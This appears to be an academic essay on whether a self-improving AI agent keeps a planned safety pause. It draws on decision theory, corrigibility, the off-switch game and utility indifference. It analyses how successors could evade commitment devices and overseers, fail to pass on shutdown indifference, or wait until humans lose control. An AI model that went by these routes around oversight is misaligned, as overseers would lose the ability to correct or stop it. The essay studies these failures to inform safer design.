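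A million dollars is worth a day's illness. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will only make you ill. Since you know this in advance, it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink it. Kavka concludes that intentions depend on reasons for acting, so you can't form an intention just because having it would benefit you, much as you can't believe something just because the belief would be useful.

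The agent with the partner faces a milder version, because the partner rewards it for being expected to pause and not for pausing.

McClennen's resolute agent intends to drink, receives the million and drinks. McClennen describes the puzzle as a coordination problem between the agent and its later self, which a policy of sticking to such plans would solve. Gauthier, in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), starts from the aim that one's life go as well as possible. He argues that we should use this aim to choose a way of deliberating, and that the best way won't always lead to the act with the best results. MacIntosh (2022) lists the principles in Gauthier's argument, including that it's never rational to act on an intention if you expect doing so to leave you worse off than if you had never formed it. The agent at rung 2 passes this test because planning to pause gained it resources worth 4 and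 pausing loses 1.25, which leaves it 2.75 ahead.

Critics can answer that getting rich doesn't make an agent rational. Meacham describes a standard reply of this kind to a similar argument about Newcomb's problem, which is that irrational people will do well if a good predictor rewards irrationality. This reply doesn't settle whether an agent should make itself resolute. At rung 0, the agent with the partner has good reason to build a successor that will pause, whether or not pausing will be rational for the successor.

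Parfit (2001) raises a harder case against Gauthier. A man makes himself disposed to ignore threats, expecting this to deter people from making them. Someone threatens him anyway, and will kill them both if he doesn't give in. Gauthier once accepted that ignoring the threat would be rational. He later held that people need not act on a disposition once they know it has failed to make their lives go better. On this revised view, if the partner's resources never arrived, the agent could drop its pause at rung 2.

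### Resisting temptation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement that the self-torturer should stop raising the current, but no such agreement that it is rational to drink the toxin. The agent with present bias is closer to the self-torturer, since its pause has benefits still to come, but Gauthier's argument fits it less well. At rung 2, with a bias factor of 0.5, the agent values the pause at −0.625, and planning to pause has gained it nothing. It passes Gauthier's test only if it counts later benefits in full, which makes the pause worth 3.75 but already assumes the view of the agent at rung 0.

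Bratman looks instead to the end of the plan. In *Strength of Will*, Holton (2009) explains Bratman's proposal that you should stick to a resolution if you would later be glad you had, and would regret it if you hadn't. This supports resisting temptation without requiring anyone to drink the toxin, since the drinker would end up ill and regret it. Holton's counterexample is Yuri, who loves both Tonia and Lara and vows lasting commitment to whichever of them he is with. He plainly ought to stick with one. But if he is contented by nature, he won't regret either choice, and if he is discontented, he will regret both.

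Regret is also an unreliable guide on the ladder. The test passes 95% of the time, and the agent then learns that it gave up 5 for nothing. An agent that skips the test never regrets it, because it either climbs safely and is pleased with the result or fails and doesn't survive. Bratman's condition yields sensible advice here only if regret means judging that the decision was a mistake given what the agent knew at the time.

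An agent that expects several pauses has another reason to keep the current one. Holton discusses the psychologist George Ainslie's idea that people reason "if I hold out now, I will hold out in the future". Suppose keeping this pause meant the agent would also keep a similar one later, which it values at 1.875 today. This pause alone is worth −0.625 to the agent, so keeping both would be worth 1.25. Holton asks whether the inference from one choice to the next is accurate. The question doesn't arise on the original ladder, which has only one pause.

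The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes a view that gives resolve a smaller role. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman consider someone who takes a break from writing a memo to surf the web. The person must stop in time to finish the memo, but no particular second matters, and they needn't have planned when to stop. Similarly, if the ladder allowed testing at many rungs, the agent could skip the rung it had planned on, as long as it tested soon enough.

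### Intentions and rule-worship

Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives two reasons for planning ahead. An agent may lack the time or other resources to deliberate when it has to act, and plans let it coordinate with other people and with its own later conduct. Both benefits would disappear if the agent kept reconsidering its plans, so it should often keep a plan even after learning something relevant.

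Suppose that reopening the plan at rung 2 lowers the agent's payoff by 0.5. The agent then gets a hint that the risk of the next step is 2.8% instead of 5%. At that risk the test saves 4.9 and loses 5, so skipping it would gain only 0.1, less than the 0.5 lost by reopening the plan. If the hint pointed to a risk of 2%, skipping would gain 1.5, and reopening the plan would be worthwhile.

An agent can't always tell these cases apart without doing the calculation it wants to avoid. Bratman therefore relies on habits about when to reconsider a plan, which he judges by their long-run results. An agent with good enough habits can reasonably leave a plan alone even when reconsidering it would have led to a better result.

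Rule utilitarianism judges acts by rules, and rules by their consequences. J. J. C. Smart asked why someone who cares about consequences should keep a rule when breaking it would clearly have better consequences. He called keeping the rule in such cases "superstitious rule-worship". An agent seems open to the same charge if it pauses because keeping plans is a good habit, even though it sees that it would do better to continue improving itself.

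Bratman replies by limiting what the habits cover. An agent must reconsider its plan when it is obvious to the agent that it would do better to drop it, even allowing for the trouble of reconsidering, unless it has a special reason to distrust its own judgement. He therefore wouldn't drink the toxin. McClennen objects that Bratman's own argument supports broader habits. If coordinating with one's later self is a benefit, a habit of keeping certain plans even in obvious cases can bring it too. Bratman accepts that coordination matters, but thinks that a person who reasons about both the habit and the act can't follow McClennen without worshipping the rule.

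His exception for distrust could justify keeping many planned pauses. An agent that knows it is prone to present bias has a reason to doubt its judgement at rung 2, where one more step would look obviously better whether or not it was. The exception is harder to apply when the successor reasons better than the agent that made the plan. As the agent gets faster at deliberating, it also saves less time by not reconsidering its plans, though the benefits of coordination remain.

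Bratman conjectures that McClennen's policy may still suit artificial planners. The designers of a machine can build in whichever strategy works best overall, without also having to justify each act to themselves. A self-improving agent at rung 0 is in the designer's position and could build a resolute successor. But the successor can also examine and redesign itself, so it can raise Smart's objection and act on it.

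### Leaving the question closed

Holton avoids rule-worship by distinguishing two ways of keeping a resolution. He thinks it is irrational to reconsider a resolution, decide that one ought to drop it, and then keep it anyway. But he thinks it can be rational not to reconsider it, even if reconsidering would have led one to drop it.

In his example, you are defending a ship, and your instruments show an attacker somewhere within a 30-degree arc. You could calculate the exact position and fire one missile, but you expect further attacks that will need your attention, so you plan to fire a barrage across the whole arc when the best moment comes. If you reconsidered at that moment, you would calculate the position and fire a single missile. The plan is still reasonable, because it was meant to spare you the calculation.

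Holton suggests that the toxin puzzle may reveal only a fact about how people happen to be made. If the world were full of billionaires who paid people for intending to drink a toxin, we might raise children not to reopen the question of whether to drink it. We already teach them not to reopen the question of whether to keep a promise, or whether to do something they have knowingly led someone to rely on. The ladder's partner relies on the agent in this way, so on Holton's view the agent has a more natural reason to pause than the toxin drinker has to drink.

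An agent can have this kind of resolve only if it can refrain from reconsidering. Holton notes that rationality might seem too fragile if so much depended on whether one reconsiders, and replies that reconsidering may be a complicated process. But a program that compares all its options at every step reconsiders automatically. To have this kind of resolve, it would have to change its design so that reaching rung 2 started the pause without a new comparison.

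### Updateless choice

An updateless agent picks the act it would have wanted to commit to before learning what it now knows, so it may have to act on a plan it never made. Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. One of its motivating problems is counterfactual mugging, from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009).

In Demski and colleagues' version, a perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100 if you would have paid on heads, and nothing otherwise. The coin has landed heads, and Omega asks for the money.

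Paying will now gain you nothing. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying was worth

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45

and a policy of refusing was worth 0. An agent that updates on the result refuses. An updateless agent pays, because it still gives tails the weight it had before the toss.

An ordinary agent that knew about the game in advance would give up almost $45 for a contract that forced it to pay. In Nesov's version, it cannot sign one because it learns of the game only after the coin has landed. An updateless agent has no use for such a contract, even if offered one, because it already does what it would have wanted to commit to.

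Gauthier's revised view doesn't support paying. The toxin drinker at least has the million, while the person who pays Omega knows that being disposed to pay has only made them poorer. Several commenters on Nesov's post objected on similar grounds. Another commenter imagined No-mega, a predictor that rewards people who would have refused to pay Omega. If No-mega also gives $100, an updateless agent should pay Omega only if it originally thought the probability of meeting No-mega instead was below 9/29, or about 31%.

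On the ladder, an updateless agent still pauses after its partner has provided the resources, because the policy of pausing was worth about 2.9 more at rung 0. But updateless choice may not help if the agent's preferences have changed. An updateless agent sets aside what it has learned, but Demski and colleagues give it the same utility function throughout. A successor with present bias could use the probabilities from rung 0, weigh the outcomes by its own preferences and still skip the pause.

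### When an agent trusts its later self

Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the chance. The two may be the same agent at different times, and the trust is always relative to some set of possible modifications. An agent that trusts its later self in this sense has no reason to restrict that self's choices in advance.

They study two versions of Dai's theory, both of which use the agent's original probabilities. In UDT 1.1, the agent chooses a whole policy at once, with a response to every possible observation. In UDT 1.0, it chooses only its response to the observation it has just made.

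Agents using UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 can choose differently when they have to coordinate with themselves. Suppose an agent must choose between a red and a green button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing for a mixture. An agent using UDT 1.1 chooses green twice. An agent using UDT 1.0 has to guess what it does on the other occasion, and it chooses red if it thinks the chance of green is below one third.

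According to all the theorems, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof for UDT 1.1 assumes only that a policy's value depends entirely on the agent's outward behaviour. Any policy that involves self-modification then has an equally good counterpart that produces the same behaviour without it.

Demski and colleagues don't find this result very satisfying. A single calculation settles every choice, so no decision-maker has to trust another. Nor could a powerful agent feasibly work out all its responses at once. They want a theorem in which an agent trusts a later self whose choices it can't predict.

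UDT 1.0 comes closer to this because it makes its choices separately. To rule out problems like the one with the buttons, a simple theorem for UDT 1.0 adds the assumption that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each response in that policy also looks at least as good as the agent's own response. Demski and colleagues call this assumption bold and unjustifiable, since it has the agent trust itself merely because it believes its own decisions are good. Their more detailed theorem replaces it and uses five assumptions in all.

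| Assumption | What it means |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | Each modification fixes one response to a different observation, and can't force further modifications |
| Fine-grained fairness | Fixing a response is worth the same as behaving identically and already being disposed to respond that way |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it will choose by UDT 1.0, though it needn't know what it will choose |
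| Action coordination | The agent is certain that its best response to one observation stays the best when it also considers its response to another |
| Faith in joint argmax | The agent expects a response chosen as part of the best pair to achieve at least the value of the best pair it can name |

Given these premises, the agent can't gain by committing to a later response in advance, because it expects its later self to choose one at least as good.

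Demski and colleagues call this a sketch and list several weaknesses. The limits on self-modification are severe. The agent must reason about its own probabilities, which is difficult even though Löb's theorem doesn't block agents of this kind. They compare the last assumption in the table to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. Modifications in their sketch also always work as intended, whereas steps on the ladder fail 5% of the time.

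Under these theorems, the later self will pause only if pausing is part of the best policy according to the agent's original probabilities. The theorems also cover only modifications that fix particular responses. They don't model an agent getting better at working out which response is best, which is what an improvement step is supposed to achieve.

### Plans made by a less capable self

An updateless agent relies on the probabilities it had at the start. For a self-improving agent those may be very poor, partly because it had not yet thought for long enough. Demski and colleagues call these starting beliefs "terrible" because at that point they could be almost anything. An agent guided by what its first version would have wanted might therefore be acting on beliefs that are close to random.

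A variation on counterfactual mugging shows what a better theory should do. In this version, Omega's coin has an unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely. You see several demonstration tosses before the one that counts. The right choice depends on how Omega decides whether to reward you on tails.

In one version, Omega considers only what you would have done after seeing the same demonstration. If h is the probability of heads given what you saw, paying is worthwhile when

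100(1 − h) > 10h

which means that h is below 10/11. After eight heads in a row h is 9/10, and you should pay. After ten in a row it is 11/12, and you should refuse.

In the other version, Omega considers every demonstration you might have seen, and gives you the $100 with a probability equal to your overall probability of paying. You should always pay, because being willing to pay after a demonstration that has probability p adds $50p to your expected reward and takes away at most $10p.

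An updateless agent therefore uses its evidence exactly when Omega takes the same evidence into account in its prediction. More generally, it acts as an ordinary agent would unless its choice in this situation affects what it gets in others. On the original ladder, nobody rewards the agent for what it would have done at a different risk. So if it learns at rung 2 that the risk is 2%, it climbs, as it would under the best conditional plan.

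The partner can change this. Suppose again that the pause loses 10, and that the risk is equally likely to turn out to be 2% or 8%. The partner offers its resources, worth 4, only if it expects a pause in both cases. Pausing at 2% leaves the agent 6.5 worse off. Even so, at rung 0, always pausing is worth about 1.1 more than pausing only at 8% and getting nothing from the partner. An updateless agent would pause at 2% because of what it stood to gain earlier, and its successor's better knowledge wouldn't change that.

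Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking in the same way, setting them aside only when it has a good reason to. They have conjectures about how to achieve this but no theorem. One difficulty is defining what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking, since its beliefs then change without new information from outside.

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) gives another reason to doubt that an agent should keep its original probabilities forever. In its example, Omega returns a week after the first mugging and asks for money again because of the same coin toss. The original probabilities still give heads and tails even odds, so the calculation still favours paying. If Omega came every week for a year, an agent that never revised its probabilities would pay $520 because of one toss it had long known it lost.

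### Ideas the earlier self could not have had

In these examples the agent knew from the start what it might learn, so its policy could include a response to each possibility. A policy can't do this for ideas the agent couldn't conceive of when it made the policy.

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin illustrate this with the game of Chicken. Alice faces a driver who can predict her perfectly. If both dare, they crash and she loses 10. If she swerves and the other driver dares, she loses 1. She adopts a policy of always daring, expecting the other driver to foresee this and swerve. The other driver dares anyway, and Alice considers for the first time that some drivers might dare whatever she does.

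A closed-minded updateless agent acts as if it had never had this thought. An open-minded one asks what probability it should have given such drivers at the outset, then follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. Alice should swerve if the probability is above 10%, because always daring would then have an expected loss of more than 1. In a reply to a reader, Macé and colleagues describe this approach as a form of deference, in which the agent recognises, when it commits, that it isn't aware of everything.

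If an open-minded agent discovered at rung 2 that it could store a copy of itself, it would therefore skip the test, as it would have planned to do if it had thought of this at rung 0. A closed-minded agent would run the test anyway.

Open-mindedness can be exploited, however. A driver who would otherwise have swerved can keep driving straight to make Alice think of reckless drivers and give way. Macé and colleagues prove that no approach can both always avoid such exploitation and always follow the policy that looks best by the agent's revised probabilities. They think following that policy matters more. On the ladder, a rival who wanted the agent to skip its test could give it clever reasons to do so. An eager successor could also find such reasons by itself.

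The agent can prepare for this at rung 0 without knowing what the ideas will be, because it can estimate how often they will be sound. Suppose it expects one climb in ten to turn up a sound reason to skip the test, and two in ten to turn up an equally convincing but mistaken one. An idea that appears at rung 2 then has a one-in-three chance of being sound. Skipping the test gains 5 if the idea is sound and loses 3.75 if it isn't, so the agent should skip it only if that chance is above about 43%, and here it should pause. A more capable successor may be better at recognising mistaken ideas, which could justify a higher estimate, but it would need evidence of this beyond its own confidence.

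## Which commitments can bind an agent against its own later reasoning?

An agent that doubts its successor's resolve can act in advance to change the choice the successor will face. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) describes asking for a hotel room without a television, which he would even pay extra for, because he knows he will want to watch the late film and wants to stop himself. The lecture describes many such devices, which differ in what they change.

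| Device | What it changes in the later choice | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the option | What the later self can do | Keeping no alcohol in the house |
| Posting a forfeit | What the act costs | Betting that one won't smoke |
| Handing over the decision | Who chooses | Asking a friend to pull out a loose tooth |
| Changing preferences | What the later self wants | Taking a tranquilliser to keep a fear in check |
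| Limiting abilities or information | What the later self can do well or find out | Avoiding the sights and smells that prompt a craving |

Ulysses combines several of these commitments. The ropes leave him unable to land, and the crew decide when to untie him. The wax in the crew's ears protects the other two devices, since a crew that heard the song might steer for the island themselves.

*Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) examines the traditional view that precommitment is a decision made while calm to forestall decisions made in the grip of emotion. Schelling reports a related proposal by Elster that the "self" who plans ahead has a claim to be the authentic one, because a person's other self is usually absorbed in the current episode. This argument is weaker for a self-improving agent, whose successor at rung 2 probably plans better than the agent at rung 0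 did. The successor may also be better at defeating its predecessor's commitment devices, so each device has to be judged partly by how well it holds up as the agent becomes more capable.

### Removing the option

At rung 0 the agent could build itself so that it can't leave rung 2 without running the test. The successor might still prefer to skip the test, but its preference would have no effect.

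The drawback is that the option stays closed even when circumstances change. Schelling imagines someone who has arranged never to smoke again and then learns that he is terminally ill, or that a harmless tobacco has gone on sale. He asks whether anyone can design a way out of a commitment that was meant to have none. On the ladder, an agent that discovered at rung 2 how to store a complete copy of itself would still have to lose 5 on a test it no longer needed.

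In *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, Schelling (1978) contrasts decisions nobody can rescind, such as having one's jaws wired shut, with milder measures, such as carrying no cigarettes and having to beg for them. The wayward self, he adds, needs control only occasionally to spoil the other self's plans, so a barrier has to hold every time.

A pause becomes harder to secure as the agent's abilities grow, because the agent will have more ways to skip the test. Suppose it blocks each way with 99% reliability, and the blocks fail independently. The pause is then 99% secure if there is one way to skip the test, about 82% secure if there are 20, and about 37% secure if there are 100. The agent would do better to remove something that every way requires, such as the resources for the next step.

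### Posting a forfeit

A forfeit leaves the agent free to skip the pause but penalizes it for doing so. With a present-bias factor of 0.5, the successor at rung 2 values the pause at −0.625, so it will pause if skipping carries an immediate forfeit of more than 0.625. If the forfeit fell due one period later, the successor would halve its value too, so the forfeit would have to exceed 1.25.

The successor may also doubt that anyone will collect. If it expects to pay with probability p, the forfeit F must satisfy

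F > (5 − 8.75β)/p

which is 0.625/p when β is 0.5. An agent can't forfeit more than it has. At rung 2 that is 175, so no forfeit works if the chance of collection is below about 0.4%.

A more capable agent may lose more by pausing, and a test may protect more of what it has. If both amounts grow in proportion, the forfeit needed to hold the agent to its pause grows in the same proportion.

| Stakes compared with the original ladder | Certain collection | 50% chance | 10% chance |
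|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.625 | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| Twice as large | 1.25 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Ten times as large | 6.25 | 12.5 | 62.5 |

If greater capability also makes collection less likely, the two effects multiply. When the stakes rise tenfold and the chance of collection falls from 100% to 10%, the required forfeit is a hundred times larger. A fixed sum set at rung 0 may therefore be adequate only for the successor the agent had in mind. The agent could instead make the forfeit a share of whatever the successor owns, though this wouldn't make collection more likely.

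A forfeit large enough to stop the successor from skipping the pause takes almost nothing from the agent, because it is never triggered. A forfeit that is slightly too small is worse than none. If the forfeit is 0.5, the successor skips the pause anyway and loses both the 0.5 and the 3.75 that the pause was worth.

A commitment also needs someone who wants to collect the penalty for breaking it. Schelling points out that a lender will pursue a debt unprompted, but nobody gains by checking whether you did your push-ups before breakfast, so you might have to reward people for reporting you. In a bet with a real friend, you risk your friend's respect more than your money, and a large bet with anyone else is hard to enforce unless a third party holds the stake. On the ladder, the partner who feels safer when the agent pauses would have a reason to collect the penalty.

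A deeper objection is that a forfeit leaves the successor wanting to skip the pause and gives it a reason to look for a way around the penalty. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) raise this objection to adding penalties to an agent's goals in *Corrigibility*. They compare it to fixing a toaster design that would burn the bread by adding a cooling element that competes with the heating coil. They would prefer an agent that never has the incentive the penalty is meant to offset.

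### Handing over the decision

Schelling opens his lecture with a scene from an old film of *Moby Dick*. Captain Ahab has lost a leg to the whale, and three sailors hold him down while the ship's blacksmith cauterises the stump. Ahab understands why they are doing it but begs them to stop, and they ignore him. Schelling first thought this an easy case. He later concluded that he had no way to decide whether Ahab's life was worth the pain, and that he was simply taking the side of the Ahab who wanted to live.

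An agent that lets a guardian decide about its pause needs one who will take sides in this way. The guardian has a harder task than the sailors, because a successor that asks to be released may have found a good reason that the earlier agent couldn't see.

No guardian has to overrule the agent if the agent itself wants to defer. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, show when it would. A robot is considering an act whose value to a person is U. It wants whatever is best for her but doesn't know U, and she does. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the act and wait. If it waits, she lets it proceed when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative. Compared with the better of the other two options, waiting gains

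Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}

The robot's expected gain from letting the person decide is never negative, and it is greater than zero whenever the robot thinks the act's utility, U, could be positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to the free-information theorem, because the robot learns from the person's decision whether the act is good.

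Suppose the act is an untested step from rung 2 of the ladder, with its value measured relative to staying there. The step has a 95% chance of being safe and gaining 12.5, which contributes 11.875 to its expected value, and a 5% chance of being unsafe and losing 175, which contributes −8.75. The smaller contribution in magnitude is 8.75, so deferring to an overseer who knows whether the step is safe is worth exactly as much as the perfect test, before subtracting any loss from waiting.

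As the agent becomes surer that the step is safe, it gains less from deferring, and the overseer has to be more reliable for deferring to be worthwhile. The last column of the following table gives the highest error rate at which it still is, assuming that waiting itself does no harm and that she is equally likely to misjudge safe and unsafe steps.

| Agent's estimate of the risk | Gain from deferring to a perfect overseer | Highest tolerable error rate |
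|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.75 | 42% |
| 1% | 1.75 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 0.175 | 1.4% |

An agent that is completely certain gains nothing by deferring to its overseer, and loses if the overseer makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off. A successor that sees its overseer as the toddler won't wait for permission, and the more capable the successor is, the more likely that view is to be correct.

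Designers can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty makes it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more acts to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the agent can learn about U only from the person's decision. An agent with other sources might prefer to consult those and then decide for itself.

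The overseer in the original game knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether its own code is legacy code written for 1.0 or modern code written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely.

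| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the human does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If it instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code, the average rises to 1.75. The assistant should therefore sometimes act without permission, even though both parties want the same thing and the human makes no mistakes.

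Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always defer without loss to an overseer who knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. Between these extremes, the agent may defer less often even when the overseer is told more or the agent is told less. If the agent can tell her everything it has observed, she can make every decision. A successor's growing private knowledge therefore weakens this device most when the successor can't explain that knowledge to its overseer.

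*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two more reasons why an agent might not defer. It might not value learning, like the risk-averse agent that preferred to choose a lottery without first finding out which event had happened. Or it might value learning but doubt that the person's decision will reveal what she really prefers.

A request to pause can still persuade an agent to stop when it would otherwise continue. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that such a request is evidence that continuing may be disastrous. Suppose an overseer asks for a pause before 90% of unsafe steps and 10% of safe ones. A request then raises the probability that the next step is unsafe from 5% to about 32%. An untested step is then worth about 127, while staying at rung 2 is worth 175, so the successor has no reason to take the step. The argument requires the successor to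 believe that the overseer can tell safe steps from unsafe ones. Thorstad also assumes that the agent cares about human preferences or about avoiding catastrophe, and he thinks that anyone who expects agents to lack such concerns needs to argue for it.

### Rewriting one's own preferences

If the successor will refuse the pause because of how it discounts the future, the agent can change that discounting. Miller and Yampolskiy build on Omohundro's view that an agent will normally protect its utility function but may alter it to influence others, for instance by acquiring a dislike of giving in to blackmail. They point out that an agent with time-inconsistent preferences may have a similar reason to alter its utility function, because it wants to influence its own later selves.

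Their agent begins with the total utility

Σₜ U(rₜ)/(1 + t)

where rₜ is the amount of resources it consumes t periods from now. To keep its later choices in line with its present ones, it changes this to

Σₜ U(rₜ)/(1 + t + m)

where m is the number of periods since the change. Each date then keeps the weight it had when the agent rewrote itself, which is the condition for consistency that Lattimore and Hutter proved.

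On the ladder, an agent with the original function values the pause at about 0.417 one period ahead but refuses it on arrival. If the agent rewrites itself one period ahead, m is 1 on arrival, the value is still 0.417, and it pauses. But the rewrite preserves whatever preferences the agent has at the time. If the agent waits until the pause is due, m is 0 and the rewrite makes its refusal permanent.

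Once the change is made, the successor agrees with the plan and has no reason to look for a way around it. Greater capability then helps, because a more capable agent is better at protecting and carrying out what it wants. That is also the danger, since the agent would be just as good at protecting a mistake. Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an agent might nevertheless leave its discount function alone, at least at first:

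1. Its creators may have prevented it from changing its utility function.
2. It may dislike the change itself, or find that it would have to abandon one of its goals.
3. It may have an easier way to bind its later self.
4. It may prefer to wait until people no longer control it.
5. Even a very short delay may lose it resources that it could never recover.
6. Relativity may deprive it of an agreed measure of elapsed time.

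The last reason arises because m counts time, which passes more slowly for a fast-moving agent. A copy returning from a long journey could have a different m from the one that stayed behind, and the two would disagree. On the ladder, the agent could avoid this by attaching its weights to events, such as reaching rung 2, instead of to a clock. The other reasons are harder to dismiss. An agent with present bias may also put off the rewrite, because the effort comes now and the benefit later.

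### Indifference to being paused

Designers could also try to build an agent that doesn't mind whether it is paused. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) begins with an AI whose motives nobody fully knows and a person ready to blow it up if it turns against humanity. A capable AI would have a reason to take control of the detonator, so Armstrong asks what would happen if it were indifferent to the explosion.

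Soares and colleagues develop a version of this for an agent with an off switch. Let Uₙ be the agent's ordinary utility function and Uₛ one that rewards shutting down. The agent maximises Uₙ if nobody presses the switch, and Uₛ + f if somebody does, where

f = E[Uₙ | not pressed] − E[Uₛ | pressed]

The term f makes up for whatever the agent expects to lose by being switched off. Suppose that pressing the switch at rung 2 makes the agent stop there for good, which is worth 175, and that it would otherwise take an untested step worth 178.125. Then f is the difference, 3.125. With a smaller f, the agent would give something up to keep people from pressing the switch, and with a larger f, it would give something up to make them press it. Since f is only a term in the agent's utility function, nobody has to give the agent anything.

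Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent shuts down when someone presses the switch, and that it won't accept any loss in Uₙ merely to change the chance that someone presses it. But they find two serious faults.

The agent has no reason to pass the arrangement on to its successor. If a successor that ignored the switch scored 0.01 higher on Uₙ, the agent would build it, however low the result scored on Uₛ, because it expects a rise in f to offset any loss in Uₛ. This fault is nearly fatal for an agent that keeps replacing itself, since the arrangement might work on the agent that first received it and disappear at the next improvement step.

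The agent also acts as if nobody will ever press the switch, which can lead it to "manage the news". Suppose it will get 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it first sets up the switch to be pressed on tails, the switch stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so it expects 10. This doesn't affect the coin, but the agent's utility function counts it as a way of avoiding bad luck. Soares and colleagues think that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this, and that the failure to pass on the shutdown arrangement looks harder to fix.

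Later work narrows the problem but doesn't remove it. *Human Control* (2023) sets out conditions under which indifference works, including that the person in charge stays vigilant and that the agent can still obey later, whatever it has done in the meantime. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) notes that if designers keep an agent exactly indifferent, its preferences often don't determine what it will do.

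Indifference can also make an agent less useful. Thorstad discusses a method from Carissa Cullen and colleagues that trains agents to have no preference between longer and shorter periods of operation. The agents collect coins in a small grid and can extend their time by pressing a button. They learn to choose a length at random and then do as well as possible within it. Thorstad objects that they often give up the extra coins available in the longer period, and that adding coins can make this loss as large as one likes. He thinks one should establish how strongly agents resist being stopped before accepting such a loss. On the ladder, an agent that chose with equal odds whether to pause would lose, on average, half of the pause's 3.75.

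### Limiting what the later self can do or know

An agent might also keep its successor from becoming capable enough to defeat the plan. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that the agent could reduce the successor's intelligence and resources, or restrict the information it receives. A successor that knew what its predecessor wanted, mostly shared its aims and understood that its own judgement was impaired might follow the plan because it feared making a worse choice on its own.

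An agent can sometimes bind its successor to a planned pause by withholding one fact. Suppose the present-bias factor is 0.6 and pausing will lose either 3 or 7, with even odds. The original plan values the test at 8.75, but the successor values it at 0.6 × 8.75, or 5.25. If the successor learns the loss in advance, it pauses when the loss is 3 but not when it is 7, although pausing at 7 would still gain 1.75 by the original plan's standards. If it doesn't know, it expects to lose 5 and pauses in both cases. Withholding the information therefore gains the planner an average of 0.875, half of 1.75. The free-information theorem doesn't apply, because the planner can't rely on its successor to use the information well.

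This device conflicts with the purpose of self-improvement more directly than any other, because a successor that can't estimate the loss from pausing may also be unable to estimate the risk of the next step. Miller and Yampolskiy warn that limiting a later self could cause it to make poor decisions, and that the method fails if the successor will face more situations than its predecessor could plan for. The device is also likely to stop working over time, since a successor good at drawing inferences may work out the missing fact.

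The agent can limit the damage by restricting only what it needs to. For example, it might let the successor think freely but deny it the resources for another step until the test is over, which is much the same as removing the option.

### Commitment and flexibility

A device that is strong enough to stop a successor from acting on a bad reason may also stop it from acting on a good one. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, examine this trade-off for someone who divides a fixed sum between consumption now, c, and consumption later, k. Before spending anything, the person learns how urgent present needs are, which the model represents by a number θ. The self that made the plan wants to maximise the average of

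θU(c) + W(k)

but the self that spends the money maximises

θU(c) + βW(k)

where U and W are the utilities of consumption in each period and β is the present-bias factor. If an outsider could verify θ, a contract could state how much to spend in each case and there would be no trade-off. But only the spending self observes it, and that self always has a reason to spend more than the plan allows.

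Amador and colleagues find that the best restriction always includes something like a minimum level of saving. They reason that if the most urgent possible need arose, the spending self would consume more than the planner would want for any need. Consuming that much can't be a sensible response to information, so the planner loses nothing by ruling it out.

A minimum length for the pause works the same way. Suppose the agent at rung 2 can test for several periods. The first period reveals half of all dangerous faults, and each further period reveals half of those that remain, so the periods save about 4.38, 2.19, 1.09 and 0.55. Each period also loses a certain amount. Only the successor will know this amount, and it decides at the start of each period whether to go on testing. Its present-bias factor is 0.5.

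| Loss per period of testing | Periods the planner would want | Periods the successor would choose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

The successor always stops one period too soon. A minimum of one period corrects the last row and does not change the others. A minimum of two would also correct the third row, for a gain of about 0.19. But it would force two periods of testing in the last row, where the planner wants only one, and lose about 1.81. The longer minimum is therefore better only if a loss of 4 is less than about a tenth as likely as a loss of 2.

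How much freedom to allow the successor depends on how strong the bias is compared with the variation in what the successor might learn. Amador and colleagues work this out for a person whose need, θ, is either low or high. When the bias is mild, the planner can offer only the two ideal divisions of the money and rely on the spending self to choose the right one. When the bias is strong enough that β is no greater than the low value of θ divided by the high one, they conclude that it is better to impose the same division in both cases. If θ is either 0.8 or 1.2, this applies when β is two thirds or less.

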